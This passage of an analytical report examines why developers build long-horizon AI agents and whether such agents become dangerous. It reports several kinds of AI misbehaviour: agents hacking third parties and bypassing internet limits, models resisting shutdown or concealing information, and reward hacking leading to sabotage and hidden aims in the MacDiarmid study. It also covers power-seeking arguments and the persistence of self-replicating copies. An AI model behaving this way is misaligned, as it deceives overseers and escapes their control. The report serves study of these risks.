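| 15 minutes | $25 | −$77 | −$77 |
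| 2 hours | $200 | $58 | $73 |
| 4 hours | $400 | $163 | $216 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $260 | $426 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $220 | $620 |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | −$60 | $540 |

Doubling an agent's horizon is worth nothing on the shortest task and $400 on the 16-hour one, which gives buyers a reason to pay for agents that can handle longer tasks and developers a reason to train them. The figures for the longest tasks are the least reliable, because real success rates may not halve as regularly as assumed and a week's work probably takes more than an hour to review.

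Cheaper computing matters much less than a higher success rate. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). In the eight-hour example, a 40% cut in computing costs saves $16, while raising the success rate from 50% to 60% saves $80.

Delegating can lose money if failures are hard to detect. If the programmer needs four hours to check the eight-hour task, delegating costs $840, more than doing the task herself. If she still takes an hour but misses one failure in five, one run in ten leaves an undetected fault. The expected cost is then $460 plus a tenth of the average damage from such a fault, so delegating loses money if that average exceeds $3,400. Test suites can catch many failures cheaply, which helps explain why programming came first.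 Buyers may also be tempted to skip the review, because that saves $100 immediately, while the damage arrives later and may fall on someone else. If the buyer had to pay for the damage, a one-in-3,800 chance per task of an agent causing a million-dollar incident would wipe out the original $260 saving. A buyer who expects outsiders to bear the loss has no financial reason to count it.

### The revenue and the bills

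Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers who pay according to use, a model it calls "pay-for-intelligence". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company expects these payments to remain the substantial majority of its revenue. Long tasks use many tokens, so a customer who moves from asking questions to running agents pays far more.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), had reported a similar figure for the end of July. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year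 and doesn't predict the next twelve months. OpenAI's figures are less certain, because Axios relied on unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and reports only weeks earlier had put the figure at just over $40 billion.

Coding agents account for a large but uncertain part of this. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributes much of Anthropic's revenue to customers who use its models for programming. In a June note, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion. That probably understates Anthropic's total revenue from coding, because other companies also build programming tools on its models. Rijo reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for work other than coding, which would buy 45 minutes of the programmer's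 time in the example above. So either most office workers have not yet handed over long tasks, or the tasks they hand over are small.

Anthropic is betting that customers will hand over more work to agents. It filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026, and its prospectus valued the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025 at $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is less than 0.2% of that. A company can more credibly claim the whole $40 trillion as its market if its agents do the work than if it only sells answers to questions. In the same document, Anthropic also warned about the autonomy it is selling. It described "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI that people misuse or allow to operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s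 IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also told investors that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information, as Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. These warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the dangers are, because companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

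Investors still bought the shares, which Anthropic sold at $83 on 18 November. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all employee shares. Anthropic raised $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares closed the next day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

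The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that pace. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it is in no immediate danger. But it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit in the second, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* notes that it must pay for much of the computing even if the company doesn't use it. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which makes building longer-horizon agents closer to a necessity.

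Customers may not be making money from agents yet. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits may lag, since a company that started using agents in the spring may not have reorganised any work around them by August. Undetected faults and time spent on review could be using up the savings, or competition could be forcing companies to pass the savings on to their own customers. Or the companies that adopted agents may be the ones that already reported a profit effect, which could have grown without changing the share. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If the savings never appear, spending on agents will eventually fall, leaving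 less money to train better ones.

### Automating the developers' own research

Developers also use their own agents. A bank that delegates a task saves the cost of that task, while a developer that delegates improving a model may make every later task cheaper or more likely to succeed, including its next research project. Much of this work is long, because a researcher has to design an experiment, write the code, watch it run, find out why it failed and decide what to try next. An agent that can manage only one of these steps leaves a person waiting to take over the next, which is Gwern's point about the overseer.

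In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that what Anthropic calls "closing the loop" is the core of its business plan. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use agents so heavily that they consume tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing a day. At $100 an hour, $10,000 would pay for 100 hours of a person's work, so OpenAI must either place a very high value on the results or expect them to become much more valuable later.

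The size of the benefit so far is in dispute. METR estimated very roughly that progress at Anthropic had become twice as fast, while OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Even while this is unsettled, a developer that suspects its rivals will get a large speed-up has a reason to seek one too.

Drexler expected AI to automate AI research, but he thought specialised services could do it under human direction, without an agent that rewrites itself. So far, practice has been closer to his description than to the older picture of a single self-improving machine. Anthropic warns of a danger common to both in its prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*: using AI in its own research may advance its models faster than its ability to make them safe.

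### Competition between firms and states

Customers who pay by use can switch quickly when a rival releases a better model. Mowshowitz attributes a slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he notes that some people blame the season instead. Revenue still grew by nearly half in three months. But Anthropic has $70 billion of bills due within a year, so it will want to avoid falling behind for long. The pressure is greater because five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

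Competition makes it hard for a developer to slow down alone, even if it would like to. Suppose two developers would each rather have both go slowly than both race. If each would do better still by racing while the other goes slowly, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down is worth little unless somebody can enforce it. If each would instead prefer to go slowly as long as the other does, each needs only good evidence that the other is going slowly. The two situations look the same from outside, because a developer that distrusts its rival will race in both.

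Anthropic's public position fits the second situation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company would support a pause only if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop dangerous development, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it would also suit a company that preferred not to stop, because no single rival can satisfy the condition. The proposal would be easier to assess if Anthropic had said what evidence of its rivals' compliance it would accept.

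Competition between states has a similar effect, and its losses are harder to insure against. Gwern pointed to military drones, where a shortage of pilots and the fear of falling behind Russia and China pushed the US armed forces towards more autonomy despite their promises to keep a person in control. Governments can use an agent that finds weaknesses in computer networks for both attack and defence, so they may hesitate to restrict the companies that build one. However, private customers and investors supplied most of the money described above, so state rivalry probably did less to start the development of agents than it does to discourage restrictions on them.

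### How far the incentives bent in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers six days later. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

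On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match it, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

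Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which made the third step less likely. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* fairly contrasts this launch with Amodei's call to slow down, but the launch does not prove that he was insincere, because he had asked for a coordinated slowdown and none had begun.

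Later in September, OpenAI went further than it had in August. After an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety. Saini and Wang note that volatile markets were leading other companies to delay their offerings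 too, and that they expected OpenAI to list by early 2027.

These were real concessions. Giving up a flagship release means giving up sales, and the September pause covered models that act through tools, the kind this report is about. But the August pauses cost less than they might seem to, because a developer that delays its next model can go on selling the current one. Stopping to fix the problem after an agent has attacked a third party may also be good business, since few companies will buy an agent they can't trust on their own network. A pause without such an incident, or one long enough to lose customers to a rival, would be stronger evidence that a developer had put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's two-week pause was between 2% and 4% of the one to two years that Amodei wanted. The broader September pause was open-ended, but it did not halt the company's agent work. In October, OpenAI's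 staff were still delegating research to agents, including jobs that monitored training runs.

The first of Amodei's steps has progressed the most since October. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November, and Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access like that of employees. Mother Jones points out that they fall far short of the bank examiners Anthropic compares them to. Anthropic still decides what access to give, and it withheld the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic also offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the work, which the co-author declined. METR takes no money from AI companies and has since tightened its rules on such conflicts of interest.

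The second step has not advanced in the same way. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the industry does. Anthropic's legal structure would allow it to be more patient than most listed companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore can't force the founders to hurry, but they can sell their shares, and suppliers will still expect payment for $895 billion of computing.

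Outside pressure could still produce a longer delay. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. Large damages would make developers pay for some of the harm that the delegation example left out. Investors could also lose patience. WGCU reports that the Nasdaq fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut, amid doubts about whether AI spending will pay off. Some of the people calling for caution now have formal power. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlying view even among people who worry about AI takeover.

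Judging by 2026, developers will probably pause again after serious incidents involving their own agents, usually for weeks. A year-long slowdown across the industry seems much less likely without a law or an agreement that rivals can verify. Forecasters who assume no deliberate slowdown should therefore still allow for some lost weeks.

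## Which capabilities would be dangerous, and whether long-horizon training produces them

An agent could do serious harm because a person directed it to, or because it was pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. In the first case, the agent needs only the ability, because the person supplies the aim. In the second, it also needs a reason to cause harm, which training would have to produce by accident. Training on long tasks clearly makes agents more capable, but the evidence that it produces harmful aims is more limited and harder to interpret.

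Developers set a high bar for "dangerous". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An agent that stole one company's customer records would do real harm, but far less than this.

### What endurance adds to each capability

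To break into a defended network, an attacker must find a way in, gain wider permissions, move between machines and reach the target without setting off an alarm. A model that only answers questions can advise on every step, but somebody with a little skill must carry them out. An agent that handles the whole chain removes the need for that person, so one attacker could run hundreds of attacks at once. An agent that can work for a long time can also use brute force, trying one possibility after another until something works. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI linked this danger to models that work longer on their own, and that the company's scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

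The danger of self-replication depends almost entirely on whether an agent can keep its copies running. Copying a model's files to a rented server is a short task, but keeping the copy running for a year means paying for computing, noticing when a provider closes the account, and moving elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that somebody finds and shuts down any given copy. A single copy would have about a 0.4% chance of lasting a year. But it would last ten weeks on average, so if each copy set up a new one every eight weeks, the number of copies would tend to grow. An agent built on an open model would also skip the hard step of stealing the files from the developer, because anyone can download them.

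OpenAI is concerned that automated AI research, which harms nobody directly, could create new capabilities and risks faster than people can find and reduce those risks. An agent that could run a research project from start to finish would add to this danger because it would not have to wait for people between steps.

Unlike a lie, which takes a single message, sabotage may take months. OpenAI gives the example of a model that gradually plants weaknesses in the code of its own safeguards. The agent would have to avoid notice in every session. Unlike a human saboteur, it would also have a limited context window, so it might have to keep a plan lasting weeks in notes that its overseers can read. It would not need notes if training had built the aim into the model, because every session would then start with the same intention.

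Long-horizon ability probably matters least for helping people make biological and chemical weapons. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. A model can do that by answering questions while the person does the work. Long-horizon ability would matter much more if the model could complete the work itself through connected laboratory equipment, which OpenAI covers with a higher threshold.

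### The argument that capable planners are dangerous in themselves

Power is useful for almost any aim. An agent asked to keep a website running for ten years would do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Carlsmith builds on this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, using an argument with six premises. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all concern the period up to 2070.

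1. Developers will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
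5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith uses *advanced capability* to mean outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, based on models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent the effects of gaining power over people reasonably accurately. The argument applies only to systems that use this awareness of power when they plan. A chatbot can explain how a coup works without planning anything, and a programming agent can plan a large database migration without considering power.

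If current agents turn out to be poor planners, that may be easy to fix. With the lookahead planner that Wang and colleagues built, a small Llama model often outperformed GPT-4o when GPT-4o reasoned step by step.

Task length matters to Carlsmith's argument because an agent needs time to benefit from gaining power. Suppose an agent takes an hour to take control of another server, which then saves it five minutes in every hour of work. It would need 12 hours of work to make up the time. An agent whose only goal is to finish its job would therefore have a reason to take over the server if the job lasted a week, but not if it lasted two hours.

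Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Estimates like these change a lot when the probability of each premise changes slightly. Six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, while six at 68% give about 10%. He also concedes that a popular analogy with chimpanzees is weak. The argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so building something more intelligent than ourselves must be unwise. But chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers can steer much of how they train an AI.

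*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar worry with a shorter argument. Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold. If the agent plans over long periods far better than people do, it would have a strong incentive to stop them from being able to withhold the reward, if it got the chance. The weak point is the assumption that the agent wants reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the model might end up caring about working code or the user's approval, or about nothing so definite. Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, because an agent with any lasting aim that people might frustrate has some reason to resist them.

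They also claim that tests are unlikely to uncover this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI, the lead author's research centre, describes the difficulty as a dilemma in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). To learn whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers have to give it an opportunity. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous, but a capable agent may notice a fake one and behave well until a real one comes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes, among the preconditions for power-seeking, that a system knows whether it is in training or in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

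Testing is still useful despite this dilemma. An agent that attacks its overseers in a test shows that it can do so and sometimes will, and only good behaviour is hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025) makes the related proposal of regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. Either rule would require somebody to decide how much capability or autonomy is too much, and a ban would cover the products that developers most want to sell.

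### Whether AI would win at long-term strategy

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman dispute the inference that an AI that seeks power would succeed in taking it. They accept that somebody may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but argue that to take over, it would also have to defeat people who have powerful AIs with short-term goals. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

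In the essay, "short-term" tasks include designing a bridge or writing software to a specification, because people can judge the product when it is finished, while running a company for a decade is long-term. Nearly all the tasks that today's long-horizon agents perform are short-term in this sense, so agents that can work for days do not refute the essay.

The main argument is that intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast lengthens, and eventually they do no better than the historical average. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, a brilliant ten-year plan may be little better than a sensible one. Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard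 deviations above the mean and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

The Swedish figures also include some evidence for the other side. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above the mean, and scores rose with company size. And differences between people are weak evidence about a system that differs from people far more than people differ from one another.

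Unpredictability also weakens the essay's argument in one respect. Detailed plans are less useful in a chaotic world, but money and computing power are useful however events turn out, so an agent that couldn't predict the next decade might have more reason to gather them. One reader objected that an AI needs a large advantage in only one kind of strategy, so the essay's argument has to rule out every kind. Another pointed out that scientists also pursue long programmes whose value nobody can judge for years.

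Even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, most of the dangers above remain. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking and software engineering, and attacking networks and automating research don't require a ten-year plan. They answer that people can use the same tools to defend themselves, for instance by writing provably secure software. That would help only where defenders adopted the tools before attackers did.

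### Wrong aims and unsteady ones

A system that seeks power has to pursue its aim steadily, and models often fail in ways that seem to serve no aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. If a model answers the same question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all *bias*. If its answers scatter, part of the error is *variance*. They define

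> error = bias² + variance
>
> error-incoherence = total variance / total error

so that 0 means a model always fails in the same way and 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier.

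Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

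However, the measure does not show what a model is trying to do. In the software repairs, a run scores 1 on each test it passes and 0 on each it fails. If a model passes a test in a fraction *q* of its runs, its error is 1 − *q*, its squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing variance by error gives an incoherence of *q*. A model that never passes the test therefore counts as perfectly coherent, even if it fails only because it can't fix the bug. One that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, although many people would call it reliable.

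Error correction also reduces variance. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced it in proportion to the number of answers. Agents acting in the world usually can't average, because they can't reset the world and try again, but they can check their work and fix mistakes, and developers train them to do so.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more important limitation. They believe the training objectives behind their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that if a developer rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would learn the wrong objective more exactly. Reward hacking is an example of this.

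### What training has produced in experiments

Training can give a small system the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which during training was the same as reaching the coin.

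The closest test on a large language model is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They took a model already trained to predict text and gave it further documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick makes a program exit early with a signal that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

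The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims.

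The researchers' most effective remedy was changing the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. So the harm seems to have come less from the cheating itself than from what it implied about the model's character. A model that has read a lot of human writing may learn that people who cheat when they shouldn't also lie and sabotage, and start acting like them.

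This result counts against one of Barak and Edelman's arguments. They imagined an AI programmer that earns a reward for each task and also writes the tests for its later work. They argued that it would not plant a faulty test to earn more later, because training rewards each task separately. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model also learned from rewards on separate tasks, but it sabotaged a tool for catching cheats. Unwanted behaviour can evidently spread without being rewarded in training, although sabotage in one run in eight falls far short of a lasting plan.

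The same figure shows how incoherence can mislead. If "no sabotage" is the correct outcome, an agent that commits sabotage in 12% of runs has an incoherence of 0.88, so its sabotage would count as mostly random under Hägele and colleagues' measure. Each attempt could still be deliberate, and a company that ran the agent a million times would face about 120,000 of them.

Ordinary safety training helped only partly. After training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have judged it safe. This supports Cohen and colleagues' doubts about testing, even if the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

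The experiment has important limits. The researchers taught the model the tricks and picked environments where they worked, so the result shows that training can produce this misbehaviour, but not how often it does. The misbehaviour was easy for them to detect. They did not compare long tasks with short ones, so the study can't show that training on longer tasks makes the misbehaviour worse. There is some reason to expect that it does, because long tasks are harder to check and give a model more opportunities to cheat, but nobody has yet isolated the effect of length.

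In its Risk Report, Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its recent models have severe hidden misalignment that shows up across many situations. One of the four supporting claims is that its training processes did not produce such misalignment, but Anthropic rates it only "somewhat unlikely" that they did. It reaches the stronger conclusion by also drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the finished models. These four arguments provide less support together than independent ones would, because a model good at hiding its aims could defeat several of them at once.

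### How a threat becomes a threshold

Developers need specific thresholds to know when to stop, and "AI could help hackers" is too vague to serve as one. OpenAI first looks for a plausible chain of events from a capability to severe harm. It tracks the capability closely if testers can measure it, if the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It then sets the threshold at the level of ability that makes the chain possible. For example, skilled labour limits how many networks criminals can attack, so a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity when it removes that limit.

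In version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, *High* means that a model significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and *Critical* means that it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment |
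| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

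OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI sets no threshold for long-horizon ability. It lists "long-range autonomy", meaning the ability to carry out a threat such as a cyberattack through a long sequence of actions without human direction, as a subject for further research. Self-replication and undermining safeguards are on the same list. A model could therefore become much better at long tasks without crossing any threshold, as long as it stayed below High in the three tracked areas. OpenAI does recognise that a model with both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy might escape the isolated systems and monitoring that the company relies on to control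 every other risk.

Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, after rating earlier models High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so, according to its *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to customers with stronger safeguards, so the Critical rating did not mean a lasting halt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the definitions may soon change.

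Until early 2026, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned goals if a model crossed its first AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confident judgements were becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect two weeks later, relies instead on published safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all deployed models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

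Anthropic's new AI research threshold describes AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic specified that this means AI capabilities improving twice as fast, though the wording could also be read as researchers becoming twice as productive. If half of progress came from researchers' work and half from adding computing power, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 50%. OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's, requiring progress at five times the 2024 rate, although the two companies use different baselines.

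Anthropic revised its weapons threshold in May, and its August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for automating AI research. In November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its safety policy just before its share offering, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A forecast of when a model will cross one of these thresholds therefore needs to name the policy version it uses.

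## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

Developers define these thresholds in words, and people can disagree about whether a model can do "entry-level research work". In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed rating AI by human working time. He called a system a "*t*-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text, while a one-month AGI would write large software applications. Nobody can test a system on most cognitive tasks, so METR's time horizon covers a narrower range, mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also doesn't require the agent to outperform human experts.

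### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR first chooses tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections: machine learning research problems (RE-Bench), longer software and security tasks (HCAST), and very short software tasks (SWAA).

METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long, because 4 is the square root of 2 × 8. Leaving out people who failed could make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since those people might have needed much longer. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because its testers are new to the tasks. Where it has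 no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

Before the main test, METR tries scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may contain reward hacking, and several people review those runs and correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

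Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the agent's predicted chance of success is

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

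*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports, for example, that METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. From 27 minutes to 289 is 3.42 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β × 3.42 must equal ln 4, or 1.386, which makes β about 0.41. With that value, every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, and the formula gives the agent a 33% chance of completing it, so the agent may still complete some tasks well beyond its 50% horizon.

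### Whether failures come at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time, and that one failure ruins the task. The agent's chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. This is the earlier formula *pⁿ* with minutes in place of steps. The agent's 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. This ratio can be checked against METR's published horizons.

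tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and METR reported the 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its evaluation of that model. All the figures come from the original suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
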